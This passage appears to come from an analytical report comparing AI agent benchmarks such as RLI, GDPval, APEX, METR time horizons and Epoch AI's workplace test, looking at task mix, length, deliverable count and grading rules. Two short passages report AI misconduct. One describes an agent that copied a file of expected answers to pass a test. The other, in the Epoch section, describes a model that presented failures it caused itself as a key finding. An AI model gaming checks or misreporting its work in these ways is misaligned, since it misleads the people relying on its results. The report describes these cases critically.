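GDPval contains some media work, with tasks that include photos, video, audio and computer-aided design (CAD) files as well as documents, according to Patwardhan and colleagues. Their results by file type suggest that text isn't always easier for AI than other formats. GPT-5 led on plain text, where they describe win rates as low overall, and Claude Opus 4.1 did best on every other type of file. They caution that the plain-text tasks tend to come from different occupations, so the format itself may not explain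 these differences.

Brand and Burnham attribute RLI's emphasis on multimedia to the rule that evaluators must be able to see or hear the output. That can only be part of the reason, because the viewer also opens Word documents, PDFs, spreadsheets and source code. The rule would therefore have allowed any amount of office work. The exclusion of writing explains some of the missing office work, and the lack of accounting, finance and editing projects explains more.

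### How closely the mix matches real freelance work

Mazeika and colleagues, who created RLI, argue that its mix of work is more realistic than that of earlier benchmarks. They sorted tasks into three groups (software engineering, research and writing, and everything else) and compared RLI with GDPval, HCAST (a benchmark of mainly software tasks) and the range of work on Upwork. They found that GDPval and HCAST consist mainly of software, research and writing, while RLI and Upwork contain much more work of other kinds.

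An AI model sorted the RLI and GDPval tasks using their briefs, and the researchers sorted the HCAST tasks by hand. Under the model's instructions, a task counts as software, or as research and writing, if someone with enough knowledge could do it using only that group's skills. Writing a report from a set of PDFs counts as research and writing, but a report that also requires running simulations goes into the third group, along with architectural drawings and educational videos.

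The boundaries between categories are debatable. The instructions count game development as software, although a game project can fail because of its artwork. Mazeika and colleagues mention web games that worked but had graphics below a professional standard. A tenth of RLI's projects are games, so the software share in the chart probably includes a lot of visual work. The model may also have misclassified some briefs.

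The Upwork figure has a more serious limitation. The model sorted only the names of Upwork's 64 categories and counted each name once, so a category with a handful of jobs counts as much as one with thousands. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a count of actual jobs would lean more towards software. The chart therefore shows that RLI resembles Upwork's list of services, but not whether it resembles what clients buy there. If software is more common among actual jobs, and agents were already good at much of it, RLI probably underestimates how often they would have succeeded on a random Upwork job.

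The claim that other benchmarks neglect creative and design work has better support. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matches the tasks in 29 AI benchmarks to US occupations. The benchmarks cover 29 of 36 occupations in computing and mathematics, but only 13 of 40 in arts and media and 19 of 56 in architecture and engineering. GDPval had the widest coverage in a comparison of agent benchmarks that DeepLearning.AI summarises in *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*, but still covered only 47.8% of work activities and 58.5% of skills. RLI concentrates on kinds of work that most benchmarks rarely test.

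### Where agents succeeded in 2025

Most of the accepted projects were creative. Mazeika and colleagues report that, across all the agents they tested, AI matched or beat the professionals on several audio jobs: making sound effects for a retro video game, separating a singer's voice from the accompaniment, and joining voice-overs to intro and outro music. Agents also succeeded with advertisements and logos, for which they could use an image generator, and with written reports, data retrieval and interactive web charts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed one of these charts, which require only code.

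Most of the projects were media work, so most of the successes could be too, even if media work was no easier than other work. If three quarters of both the projects and the successes were creative, the success rate would be the same for creative and other work. The pattern of successes therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that the emphasis on media kept scores low. The makers name types of successful project but don't say how many there were of each. All the test runs together produced only 27 accepted deliverables, some possibly for the same project, so a breakdown into 23 categories would consist mostly of zeros.

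Scale AI divided the work differently, into creating something from scratch, which agents did well, and complex editing or following a precise brief, which they did badly. In its example of a failure, a client wanted a different diamond cut on an existing ring, but the agent ignored the picture of the ring and generated two new rings that didn't match each other. The audio successes don't fit this division well, because separating a voice from its accompaniment and joining recordings are both editing. It may be more accurate to say that agents succeeded where one tool or a short program could do most of the job, and where they could tell whether the result was right without looking or listening closely. Mazeika and colleagues also link many failures to agents' inability to check their own work, especially in architecture, games and web development.

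Newer models have changed which kinds of work are hard. In mid-2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that models could finish work such as digital art and coding in minutes but still couldn't transcribe music or playtest a real-time game. In its examples, architecture and animation had visibly improved but remained below a professional standard. Of the three models compared, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 produced the best floor plans and 3D models of an apartment, but a client still wouldn't have accepted them. Media work therefore includes some of the easiest and some of the hardest projects for AI, and a single pass rate would hide those differences.

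Results on office work also vary by task and sector. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reports that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 usually beat human experts on GDPval's software development tasks, but both usually lost to the experts across the whole benchmark. Patwardhan and colleagues found that the strongest models nearly matched the experts in government, retail and wholesale trade, while in some other sectors every model had a low win rate.

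### How much the mix can change a score

A benchmark's overall score is an average of the pass rates for each kind of work, weighted by how common each kind is:

overall score = sum over kinds of work of (share of tasks × pass rate)

A hypothetical agent that passes 50% of text tasks and 1% of multimedia tasks would score 45.1% on a benchmark with 90% text and 10% multimedia (0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 1%). If the proportions were reversed, it would score 5.9% (0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 1%). The mix of tasks alone can therefore produce a gap nearly as large as the one between GDPval and RLI.

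The example doesn't prove that the mix did so, because the pass rates are invented. RLI's results also limit what the text pass rate could be. Eight of its categories are mainly text or data work, including translation, contract law and market research, so the set has at least eight such projects. It probably has fewer than 60, because the design, media and game groups make up about three quarters of the 240.

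GPT-5 completed four RLI projects. Even if all four were text or data projects, its pass rate on that work would be 50% if RLI had eight such projects, 17% if it had 24, and 7% if it had 60. Its score on GDPval was about 40%. The mix of work could explain the whole gap only if RLI had very few text or data projects and they included almost all of GPT-5's successes. That is unlikely, since most of the successes across all agents were creative projects. GPT-5 probably also did worse on RLI's text or data projects than on GDPval's tasks, for reasons such as the projects' length or the standard of judging.

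The best evidence that the kind of work matters a lot comes from SWE-Lancer, where GPT-5.2 completed 74.6% of the engineering jobs, compared with at most 2.5% of RLI's projects. But software jobs for a single company also tend to be smaller than RLI projects, and SWE-Lancer's are graded by automated tests, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the kind of work either.

To measure how much the mix of work affects the scores, researchers would need to run the same model with the same tools on both benchmarks, sort the tasks by the same scheme, and record the number of tasks and the pass rate for each kind of work. They could then calculate what the model would have scored on RLI with GDPval's mix of work, and on GDPval with RLI's. The table does this with invented figures, chosen so that the totals are close to the real headline scores.

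| Hypothetical case | Text pass rate | Media pass rate | Text share | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like GDPval | 50% | 10% | 90% | 46% |
| Like RLI | 15% | 1% | 10% | 2.4% |
| RLI pass rates with GDPval's mix | 15% | 1% | 90% | 13.6% |
| GDPval pass rates with RLI's mix | 50% | 10% | 10% | 14% |

The gap in this example is 43.6 points. If the RLI-like benchmark had the GDPval-like mix of work, its score would rise by 11.2 points, about a quarter of the gap. If the GDPval-like benchmark had the RLI-like mix, its score would fall by 32 points, nearly three quarters of the gap. Both calculations are correct, but they differ because a change in the mix matters more when the pass rates for text and media are further apart. Those rates differ by 14 points on the RLI-like benchmark and by 40 on the GDPval-like one. Even complete data might therefore give a range for the effect of the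 mix rather than one percentage.

The October 2025 results would be of little use for such a calculation. The 240 projects are spread over 23 categories, about ten in each, so an agent that passes 2.5% of them will have no successes in most categories. Current scores are high enough to compare broad groups such as video, design, software and text. Hinchcliffe gives 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, which corresponds to about 99 accepted projects.

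## Project length and the number of parts that must be right

The number of separate files in an RLI project, all of which have to be right, may matter more than the hours the project takes. RLI's projects do take people longer than the tasks in GDPval or APEX-Agents, and Brand and Burnham give length as one of two reasons why the best RLI score was still only 4% in February 2026. Their other reason is that models are generally weaker at multimedia than at text. By July 2026, however, agents were completing enough projects for the Center for AI Safety to check whether length mattered, and it found that they did no worse on long projects than on short ones.

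### How long the projects take

Few of the projects take weeks. The median of 11.5 hours is about a day and a half of work, and the mean of 28.9 hours is less than four days. The longest took 450 hours, or about eleven working weeks. Mazeika and colleagues found that completion times are roughly log-normal. In a log-normal distribution with this median and mean, about 40% of projects take less than 8 hours, 18% take more than 40 and 8% take more than 80.

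These figures are approximate. The freelancers reported their own hours, often in round numbers, and the times cover only 84% of the projects. Where someone gave a range, Mazeika and colleagues used the midpoint. Brand and Burnham find it somewhat reassuring that the hours correlate well with the prices (0.785, with both on a logarithmic scale). But the same freelancers reported both numbers, and could have worked out the hours from a price they remembered. Mazeika and colleagues also checked 275 completed Upwork jobs from a random sample of 60 freelancers and found a similar average length.

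RLI's projects and GDPval's tasks overlap considerably in length. Patwardhan and colleagues report that a quarter of GDPval's public tasks take ten hours or more, and that the longest task in the full set takes 605 hours, which is longer than any RLI project. If the log-normal estimate is right, nearly half of RLI's projects take less than ten hours.

Length can explain only part of the gap, because many projects in the two benchmarks are similarly long. Half of GDPval's public tasks take five hours or less, and by the same estimate so do about 27% of RLI's projects, or 65 of them. GPT-5 completed four RLI projects of any length. Even if all four were among those 65, it completed only about 6% of the short projects, while it matched or beat experts on about 40% of GDPval's tasks, including the long ones.

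### How errors could add up over a long task

A longer task has more steps, and each step is a chance to go wrong. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and never repairs a mistake, then:

chance of getting all *n* steps right = *p*ⁿ

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete 100 steps without an error 37% of the time, and 300 steps only 5% of the time. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) describes a prominent view that language models' performance falls exponentially with the number of steps that depend on one another.

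Agents can repair some of their mistakes, however. If an agent makes an error on a share *e* of its steps, and catches and fixes a share *r* of those errors, then:

chance of getting all *n* steps right = (1 − *e* × (1 − *r*))ⁿ

An agent that makes an error on 1% of steps has a 5% chance of getting through 300 steps without one. If it repairs nine in ten of its errors, its chance of finishing with none left unrepaired rises to 74%. An agent's ability to check its work can therefore matter as much as its skill at each step.

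The best-known evidence that AI finds longer tasks harder comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives each model a time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes half the time. METR built the measure on software tasks that a program can score. It timed software engineers on them, with about four attempts per task, and averaged the times of the successful attempts. For 29% of the tasks it had no valid timing and used an expert's value, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. It then ran each model on the tasks many times and fitted a curve:

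log-odds of success = *a* − *b* × log₂(human time)

time horizon = 2^(*a* ÷ *b*)

Here *a* reflects how capable the model is, and *b* reflects how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The method works well on software. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that the time a task takes humans is a good predictor of how hard it is for AI, except that tasks of two to 30 minutes are all about equally hard. Horizons have also grown quickly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which introduced the measure, gives OpenAI's o3 a horizon of about 110 minutes and attributes the growth mainly to models becoming more reliable and adapting better to mistakes. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that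 by November 2026 public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

The 27-hour figure applies to tasks with checkable answers. Models did worse when METR tested them on work that requires judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says that the models designed AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful, and that they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Most RLI projects also have no automatic test of success, since no program can decide whether a client would like a bathroom design.

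### Why time horizons don't fit RLI

In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety grouped RLI's projects by how long they took the human professionals and calculated each model's pass rate in each group. Pass rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. The center concluded that time horizons describe the results poorly and kept the automation rate as its main measure.

A time horizon has no useful meaning when the pass rate stays flat or rises with project length. If the pass rate is the same at every length, *b* is zero and the formula has no answer. Claude Fable 5 passed 15.8% of the projects, and a flat line at that rate would never cross 50%. If the pass rate rises with length, *b* is negative. The formula then gives a number, but the model would do better on projects longer than that "horizon" than on shorter ones.

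Models with long software horizons still failed short freelance projects, which is another sign of the mismatch. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's software horizon at about 12 hours, slightly longer than the median RLI project. If freelance work followed the same curve, the model would have completed about half of RLI, but it completed 4.2%. Cotra, who works at METR, warns that the estimate is noisy because METR had few very long tasks, and the 95% interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. But even a 5.3-hour horizon would imply a much higher RLI score, because about 28% of the projects should be shorter than that, and passing half of them would give 14%.

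The mismatch had shrunk by November 2026, when the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on RLI. Some mismatch remained, because a horizon well above the median project length would imply a pass rate of more than 50%. Since March, the best RLI score had grown almost tenfold while the longest software horizon had roughly doubled, so most of the RLI gain probably came from something other than handling longer tasks.

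The July result has three important limits. The first is the small number of successes. Claude Fable 5 completed 38 projects, of which about 32 should have a recorded time. If the projects were split by length into five groups of 40, each group would average about six successes, and the 95% interval for six out of 40 runs from 7% to 29%. A moderate decline in success with project length could therefore go unnoticed, though a steep one, such as a fall from 12 successes among the shortest projects to one among the longest, would probably be visible.

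Errors in the reported hours would also flatten the curve, because some projects that look long were short. If a typical report is off by a factor of two, the measured slope would be about a quarter too shallow, so a real decline would look weaker but would still appear. METR's data have a similar weakness. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

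The mix of work is a bigger problem. In July, agents could finish hours' worth of coding but couldn't do a quick music transcription. If many of the longer projects are of kinds that agents do well, the overall curve can be flat even though length makes every kind of work harder. Suppose an agent passes 40% of short coding projects and 20% of long ones, and 10% of short media projects and 5% of long ones. If coding makes up 20% of the short projects and 70% of the long ones, the agent passes 16% of short projects and 15.5% of long ones overall, even though its pass rate for each kind of work is half as high on long projects.

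The July result shows that the hours a human needs for an RLI project are a poor guide to whether an agent will complete it. Length may still make projects harder for agents, but differences between kinds of work are large enough to hide any such effect.

### Evidence from other kinds of work

Mertens and colleagues found that language models' success rates on office work fell only slightly as tasks got longer. They had experienced workers rate the answers of 41 models on more than 12,000 examples of text-based job tasks, most of which take people between one and ten hours. An answer counted as a success if the worker thought a manager would accept it without edits. The success rate averaged 60% and fell by about 6.6 percentage points for each tenfold increase in task length. In roughly half of the job families, such as management or legal work, they found no statistically significant decline.

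They suggest that the slope may reflect how many steps depend on earlier ones. This would explain why software is different. A programmer who misunderstands the code at the start will build everything else on that mistake, while a weak paragraph in a long report may leave the other sections intact. The study covers only tasks for which GPT-4 predicted that a language model would save at least 10% of the time, so it provides little evidence about work that models can't do at all.

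METR itself had reasons to doubt that software horizons would carry over to other work. Its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) calls the restriction to software and research tasks an important limitation and tries the method on other activities, including self-driving and computer use. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR found only a low correlation between human time and AI success on video-understanding tasks. The transfer is uncertain even for technical work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures OpenAI and Google published on their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Part of this gap may come from the method, because the extrapolated horizons were converted from a general index of AI capability rather than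 measured by METR.

Scores on different benchmarks don't fall steadily as tasks get longer either. In February 2026, the top score was 30% on APEX-Agents' two-hour tasks, 74% on GDPval's seven-hour tasks and 4% on RLI's 29-hour projects. This is weak evidence about length, because the three benchmarks differ in nearly everything else.

These results allow a rough estimate of how much project length could have lowered GPT-5's score. The model scored about 40% on GDPval's public tasks, which take 9.5 hours on average, and RLI's projects take about three times as long. The table treats the 40% as a success rate and shows what it would become on projects of RLI's length if nothing else changed.

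| Assumption about length | Predicted score for GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| No effect, as in RLI's July 2026 results | 40% |
| Shallow decline, as in Mertens and colleagues' office tasks | 37% |
| Constant error rate per hour, comparing median lengths | 12% |
| Constant error rate per hour, comparing mean lengths | 6% |
| Actual RLI score | 1.7% |

Length is a major cause only under the pessimistic assumption, and even then the predicted score is several times the actual one. In the two rows based on data from fields other than software, length alone seems to explain very little.

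### Many files that have to agree

Hours are an imperfect measure of how much an agent has to get right. Brand and Burnham looked at the ten public projects and concluded that the multimedia work takes people so long because it has many fiddly details. Some of those details just take a long time to do by hand, but others are separate requirements, and an agent that misses any important one can fail the whole project.

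The apartment design project has an unusually long list of deliverables. For each of three bathroom designs, the client wants at least three rendered views, including one from above, and a board showing them beside material samples. The client also wants images of the wall finishes and the 3D model in two formats. Each of six furniture layouts needs its own PDF, with dimensions in feet and inches, and one CAD drawing must contain all six. The agent must then pick one layout and draw four more plans for it, covering the ceiling and lighting, the toilet installation, the electrical equipment and the floors. It must also trace the official floor plan cleanly in two formats. That makes at least 28 files, even if one 3D model covers all three bathrooms and they share a single wall finish.

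The freelancer reported spending 22 hours on this project, less than the RLI average. The earbuds project took 60 hours but required only about seven files. A project can therefore be short and still have many parts that must be right.

The files also have to agree with one another. The apartment's official plan is metric, while the layouts must be in imperial units. One of the supplied images shows a door between the living room and the veranda. If the agent misplaces this door when it traces the plan, the mistake can spread to all six layouts, the combined drawing and the electrical plan. When the Center for AI Safety ran the project in 2026, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce a good-looking picture of the bathroom, but the picture didn't match its 3D model, which was misshapen and had no surface textures.

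The same arithmetic applies to parts as to steps. The table shows the chance that every part is acceptable, if the parts succeed or fail independently.

| Number of parts | Each part right 90% of the time | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| 5 | 59% | 77% | 95% |
| 12 | 28% | 54% | 89% |
| 28 | 5% | 24% | 75% |

If failures were independent, an agent that does each of twelve parts correctly 90% of the time would finish the whole project only 28% of the time. In practice, failures tend to occur together, because one misread measurement can ruin several files and understanding the brief well helps with all of them. This raises the chance of complete success above the figures in the table, though never above the chance of getting the hardest part right. Clients may also accept work with a small flaw. However, the table leaves out the requirement that the files match, which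 makes success less likely.

The number of parts could account for most of the gap with GDPval, whose median public task requires one file. Suppose GPT-5 did each part of an RLI project to a professional standard 40% of the time, which is about its score on GDPval. It would complete 2.6% of projects with four independent parts and 1.0% of those with five, and its RLI score of 1.7% lies between the two. But many parts of RLI projects are 3D models or videos, which are probably harder for it than GDPval's documents, and some projects need only one or two files. Comparing pass rates by the number of required files, as the Center for AI Safety did for hours, would test this explanation.

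### What went wrong in the rejected work

Mazeika and colleagues grouped the written reasons from about 400 evaluations into four kinds of problem. A deliverable could have more than one.

| Problem | Share of AI deliverables | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Childlike drawings made of basic shapes, robotic voice-overs |
| Incomplete | 35.7% | An eight-second video in place of an eight-minute one, missing source files |
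| Corrupted files | 17.6% | Empty files, unusable formats |
| Inconsistencies | 14.8% | A house that looks different from one view to the next |

Evaluators recorded poor quality, the most common problem, in 45.6% of deliverables. The other 54.4% had at least one of the remaining three problems. Between 36% and 53% of deliverables were incomplete or had corrupted files, depending on how much those two groups overlap, so many attempts failed before the finer points of design mattered.

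These percentages can't show how many projects would have passed if the agents had submitted every file in working order. Evaluators were told to stop as soon as they found a flaw that made the work unusable, so a deliverable with missing files may also have had quality problems that nobody recorded. The default one-hour limit on the desktop agents' sessions may also have caused some of the incomplete work.

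Many of the recorded failures would have been easy to notice. An agent can find a corrupted file by opening it and read a video's length from the file's properties. Checking whether an animation looks professional is much harder, and agents did this kind of check worst. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still completed only five projects even though the testers told it to inspect screenshots of its files and check its code for errors. In 2026, the Center for AI Safety observed that agents still overrated their own output, so it added a second agent to criticise the work.

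Better checking helps most on projects with many parts. If an agent raised its success rate on each of 28 independent files from 90% to 97.6%, its chance of completing the whole project would rise from 5% to 50%. It could make much of that improvement by finding and fixing its own mistakes, even if its first drafts were no better.

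## What counts as a success, and who judges it

A project earns credit on RLI only if a client would accept the whole thing, while an answer on APEX earns marks for each requirement it meets. That difference alone could explain much of the gap between their scores. It explains far less of the gap between RLI and GDPval, because in both, people compare the AI's work with a professional's.

### How evaluators reach a verdict on RLI

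RLI's evaluators are a mix of trained workers and subject experts. Before they start, they study videos and documents that explain the procedure and describe common AI mistakes. These include nonsensical text in pictures, objects that change shape from one file to the next, and pixel images submitted when the client asked for vector graphics, which stay sharp at any size.

An evaluator reads each project's brief and looks through the reference deliverable to learn what finished work should look like, then opens the AI's files in a web viewer and checks them against both. Mazeika and colleagues asked evaluators to spend no more than 20 minutes on each evaluation, and the average was 11.4 minutes. Evaluators who find a flaw that makes the work unusable stop and fail the project. Otherwise, they give the work one of the three ratings and write a justification. Three evaluators judge each project,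 and the majority decides the result.

The reference sets the standard even where it is imperfect. If the freelancer made a small mistake or left out something minor, evaluators mustn't fail the AI for the same fault. Some freelancers added features that weren't in the brief, and evaluators then see a note in the viewer to ignore those features.

The ratings have no clear category for work that is slightly worse than the reference but still good enough for a client to accept. A 1 is for work so far below the reference that a client would refuse it, and a 2 is for work that satisfies the brief as well as the reference does. If evaluators gave the in-between work a 1, the automation rate understates how much of the AI's output clients could have used. This probably affected few projects in October 2025, when most deliverables had obvious faults, but it matters more for recent models.

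Obvious faults also explain why RLI's evaluators were so quick. GDPval's experts needed 109 minutes on average to review a model's attempt, nearly ten times as long, even though GDPval's tasks take people much less time than RLI's. Mazeika and colleagues expect evaluation to become slower and evaluators to agree less often as AI improves. They suggest using more experienced evaluators and giving them more time.

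### What the agreement figure and the audits show

Evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time on whether the AI's work was acceptable. The figure sounds reassuring, but it says little when nearly every verdict is a rejection. Suppose two evaluators ignore the work and each accept a random share *q* of the deliverables. They will still agree whenever both accept or both reject:

chance agreement = *q*² + (1 − *q*)²

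If *q* is 2.5%, they agree 95.1% of the time, slightly more often than the real evaluators did.

The evaluators weren't choosing at random. If they had been, two out of three would have accepted the same deliverable less than once in 240 projects, but Manus had six accepted. But the 94.4% agreement rate mainly reflects how easy the failures were to recognise. A more useful figure would be how often all three evaluators accepted the same successful deliverable.

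A disagreement rate of 5.6% means that about 13 of an agent's 240 projects were contested if the testers called in a third evaluator only when the first two differed, or about 20 if all three always voted. Either way, evaluators disagreed about more of an agent's projects than they accepted. Most of the contested deliverables must have been rejected, and a slightly more lenient group of evaluators could have doubled or tripled the score, though it would still have been below 10%.

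In auditing these verdicts, the makers checked acceptances more thoroughly than rejections. They rechecked every accepted deliverable, which could only lower the score, but looked for wrongly failed work in just 50 projects and found none. A random sample of that size would contain only about three or four contested deliverables, so most of the cases were easy. Regrading all the contested rejections would have been a stronger test, and at 13 to 20 projects per agent, it wouldn't have taken long.

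Evaluators agreed much less about which of two AI deliverables was better, the judgment used to calculate the Elo ratings. They gave the same answer 56.9% of the time, compared with about 33% if they had guessed among the three options. They preferred opposite deliverables only 5.9% of the time, so in most disagreements one evaluator preferred a deliverable and another called it a tie.

### One floor plan under four grading rules

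A client might ask for a floor plan of a flat and list ten requirements. Nine concern the drawing, such as correct dimensions and door positions, and the tenth is an editable CAD file for the builder. An agent returns an accurate, clearly drawn PDF and a CAD file that won't open.

This project would almost certainly fail on RLI. The evaluator would try the CAD file, find it unusable, and give the work a 1. The quality of the PDF wouldn't matter, because the builder can't work from it.

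In GDPval's blind comparison, most experts would probably choose the package whose files all open, but an expert who cares more about the drawing might choose the AI's. If one expert in three did so, averaging their choices would give the model a third of a win for the floor plan, even though a single comparison gives no partial credit.

Under an APEX-style rubric, the floor plan earns 90% if the ten requirements carry equal weight, because the missing CAD file loses only one mark. That would be so even with a rubric carefully written by experts. *The AI Productivity Index* (2025) reports that 137 experts, with an average of more than seven years in their industry, worked on the extended version of APEX. Each wrote a task from their own daily work and, after a reviewer approved it, wrote a rubric that a reviewer also checked. The same floor plan would fail on APEX-Agents, which passes or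 fails whole tasks.

SWE-Lancer uses software tests to grade its engineering jobs. Such tests would fail the floor plan if one of them tried to open the CAD file, but would pass it if they checked only that a file with the right name existed. Passing a test also doesn't show how the agent got its result. Scale Labs, part of Scale AI, describes an agent that had to write two financial risk reports but skipped the analysis, found the file with the expected answers and copied them into its output, which passed.

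Two more versions of the floor plan show where the rules differ most. In one, every file opens and the drawing meets all ten requirements, but the labels overlap and the line work is clumsy. In the other, the plan is competent but a little plainer than the professional's.

| Imagined floor plan | RLI | GDPval | Rubric with partial marks | Software tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good drawing, CAD file won't open | Fails | Mostly loses | 90% | Fails if a test opens the file |
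| All ten requirements met, badly drawn | Fails | Loses | 100% | Passes |
| All ten requirements met, slightly plain | Probably passes | Loses or ties | 100% | Passes |

The badly drawn plan shows why RLI stopped using rubrics. Early evaluations used a detailed rubric for each project, but work could satisfy every item and still fall below a professional standard, especially in design. RLI replaced the rubrics with an overall judgment, similar to the way reviewers assess scientific papers or grant applications. This was also quicker, because evaluators could go straight to a serious problem.

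For other work, rubrics may be better. Brand and Burnham consider them reasonable for APEX-Agents, where most answers depend on facts that a grader can check one by one, such as a present value. An overall judgment depends more on the person making it, and a client who disagreed with it would have only a short written justification to examine.

RLI's rule isn't obviously stricter than GDPval's. The slightly plain floor plan would probably succeed on RLI, where matching the reference is enough, but it would lose on GDPval if the expert preferred the professional's version. GDPval's rule is more lenient when the professional's work is poor, because the AI can then win with something no client would want. RLI's references are less likely to be that poor, since most are work a client paid for. GPT-5 scored about 40% on GDPval and 1.7% on RLI, and swapping the rules seems unlikely to move either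 score by more than a small part of that difference.

### High marks and no finished tasks at Epoch AI

An Epoch AI test gives the clearest evidence of how much a grading rule can matter. Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own operations and graded the results by hand against the standard it sets for employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in the November 2026 round, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 about 82%. None of the six met the full standard on any task, so counting only finished tasks would have lowered the best model's score from about 82% to zero.

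The first round of Epoch's test, in October, had 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, each model got roughly the context a new employee would get, along with its own workspace and Google account. Each model had one attempt and no human help.

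Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led that round with 65% each, meaning their work met 65% of the requirements on which Epoch would assess an employee. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn against reading this as 65% of the way to automation, because the models may have met mostly the easier requirements. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. An experiment like this can earn marks for its code and write-up even though its conclusion would mislead anyone who relied on it.

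Fable 5.1 had a different problem when Epoch asked it for a graphic. Despite being given many examples of the house style, it produced a chart too crowded to read easily. One of Epoch's designers made a simple chart from the same request. Hong and colleagues say they would have rejected or sent back all of these submissions if a person had handed them in.

A model can have a high average score without completing any tasks. If each task has ten requirements and the model has an independent 82% chance of meeting each one, it will meet all ten about one time in seven. Across only about a dozen tasks, it would then probably complete one or two, but completing none wouldn't be very surprising.

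The score of zero understates what the models can do, for two reasons. First, Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its own work. The zero therefore covers only tasks that models hadn't already mastered. Second, the test holds models to an employee's standard, which is demanding. Hong found that two Claude models reached a contractor's standard when they analysed a data centre, but not an employee's.

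The second point matters for comparisons with RLI, whose reference is a freelancer's work. Fable 5.2 finished none of Epoch's tasks to the employee standard but had 41.3% of RLI's projects accepted. These results could both be accurate, since the tests differ in the kinds of work as well as the standards. Epoch's test has an advantage over RLI and GDPval in that Epoch would have used the work, so its staff could judge it as real customers.

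### Whether RLI's evaluators were fair to the AI

RLI's evaluators knew which work was human because the viewer showed the professional's version as the reference and the AI's as the alternative. They had also been trained to look for typical AI faults. Someone who expects an AI to fail may treat an ambiguous detail as a mistake. GDPval reduces this risk by removing the labels, although an expert may still recognise a model's style.

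Hiding from evaluators whether AI made the work would probably have changed few RLI verdicts in 2025. Evaluators could reject an empty file or an eight-second video without knowing who made it, and robotic voice-overs would have revealed the source anyway. The source of some work would be easier to hide now. In a December 2026 analysis by Luke Emberson and Amreeta Das, listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, US adults correctly identified AI-generated images from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time, compared with 71% for images from early versions of Midjourney, an image generator.

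Evaluator bias would have to be very large to explain the gap with GDPval. If 40% of GPT-5's deliverables were acceptable, that would be 96 projects, and the evaluators would have wrongly rejected 92 of them. A random sample of 50 deliverables should then contain about 19 wrong rejections, and the audit found none. The two researchers who did the audit had helped make the benchmark, so they weren't neutral, but they are unlikely to have missed that many. A smaller bias that affected only the contested projects is possible.

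A stronger objection is that the benchmark has no human score for comparison. Mazeika and colleagues compare the AI's work with one professional's version of each project and don't report how a second professional would have done. The second professional might also misread a brief or choose a style that the evaluators like less. The original versions also had an advantage, because freelancers chose which past work to offer and the benchmark's makers picked some projects as high-quality examples. A human freelancer scored the same way would therefore have an automation rate below 100%, perhaps well below.

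A second freelancer's success rate would probably be far above 2.5%. If evaluators compared two equally good freelancers fairly, each would match or beat the other at least half the time, because ties count as successes. The missing human comparison hardly matters for the October 2025 result but matters a lot for later ones. Suppose a second freelancer would succeed on 70% of the projects. Manus, at 2.5%, would then have reached under 4% of the human rate, while Fable 5.2, at 41.3%, would have reached 59% of it. Hiring new freelancers for even 50 of the projects would give a rough estimate of the human rate.

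Brand and Burnham raise a third doubt, which also applies to GDPval. They write that little is known about how the judges make these comparisons, including whether they think like customers with money at stake or respond to superficial features. RLI's evaluators were instructed and trained to take the perspective of a reasonable client, but they weren't paying for the work and never had to use it.

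This could make the evaluators too lenient. In 11 minutes, an evaluator can see that a 3D model looks right, but a client who sends it to a manufacturer may later discover that the parts don't fit. The web viewer also makes some faults harder to find because it only partly supports complex layer effects in Photoshop files, which a designer would open in Photoshop.

In other ways the evaluators were stricter than a client would be. A client who received the floor plan with the broken CAD file would probably ask for another copy, whereas on RLI the agent gets no second attempt. The evaluators also ignored price, although some clients would accept a weaker logo if it cost them a few dollars instead of a few hundred. Since the evaluators were more lenient than clients in some ways and stricter in others, it isn't clear whether real clients would have accepted more of the AI's work than the evaluators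 did.

### An AI judge that accepted too much

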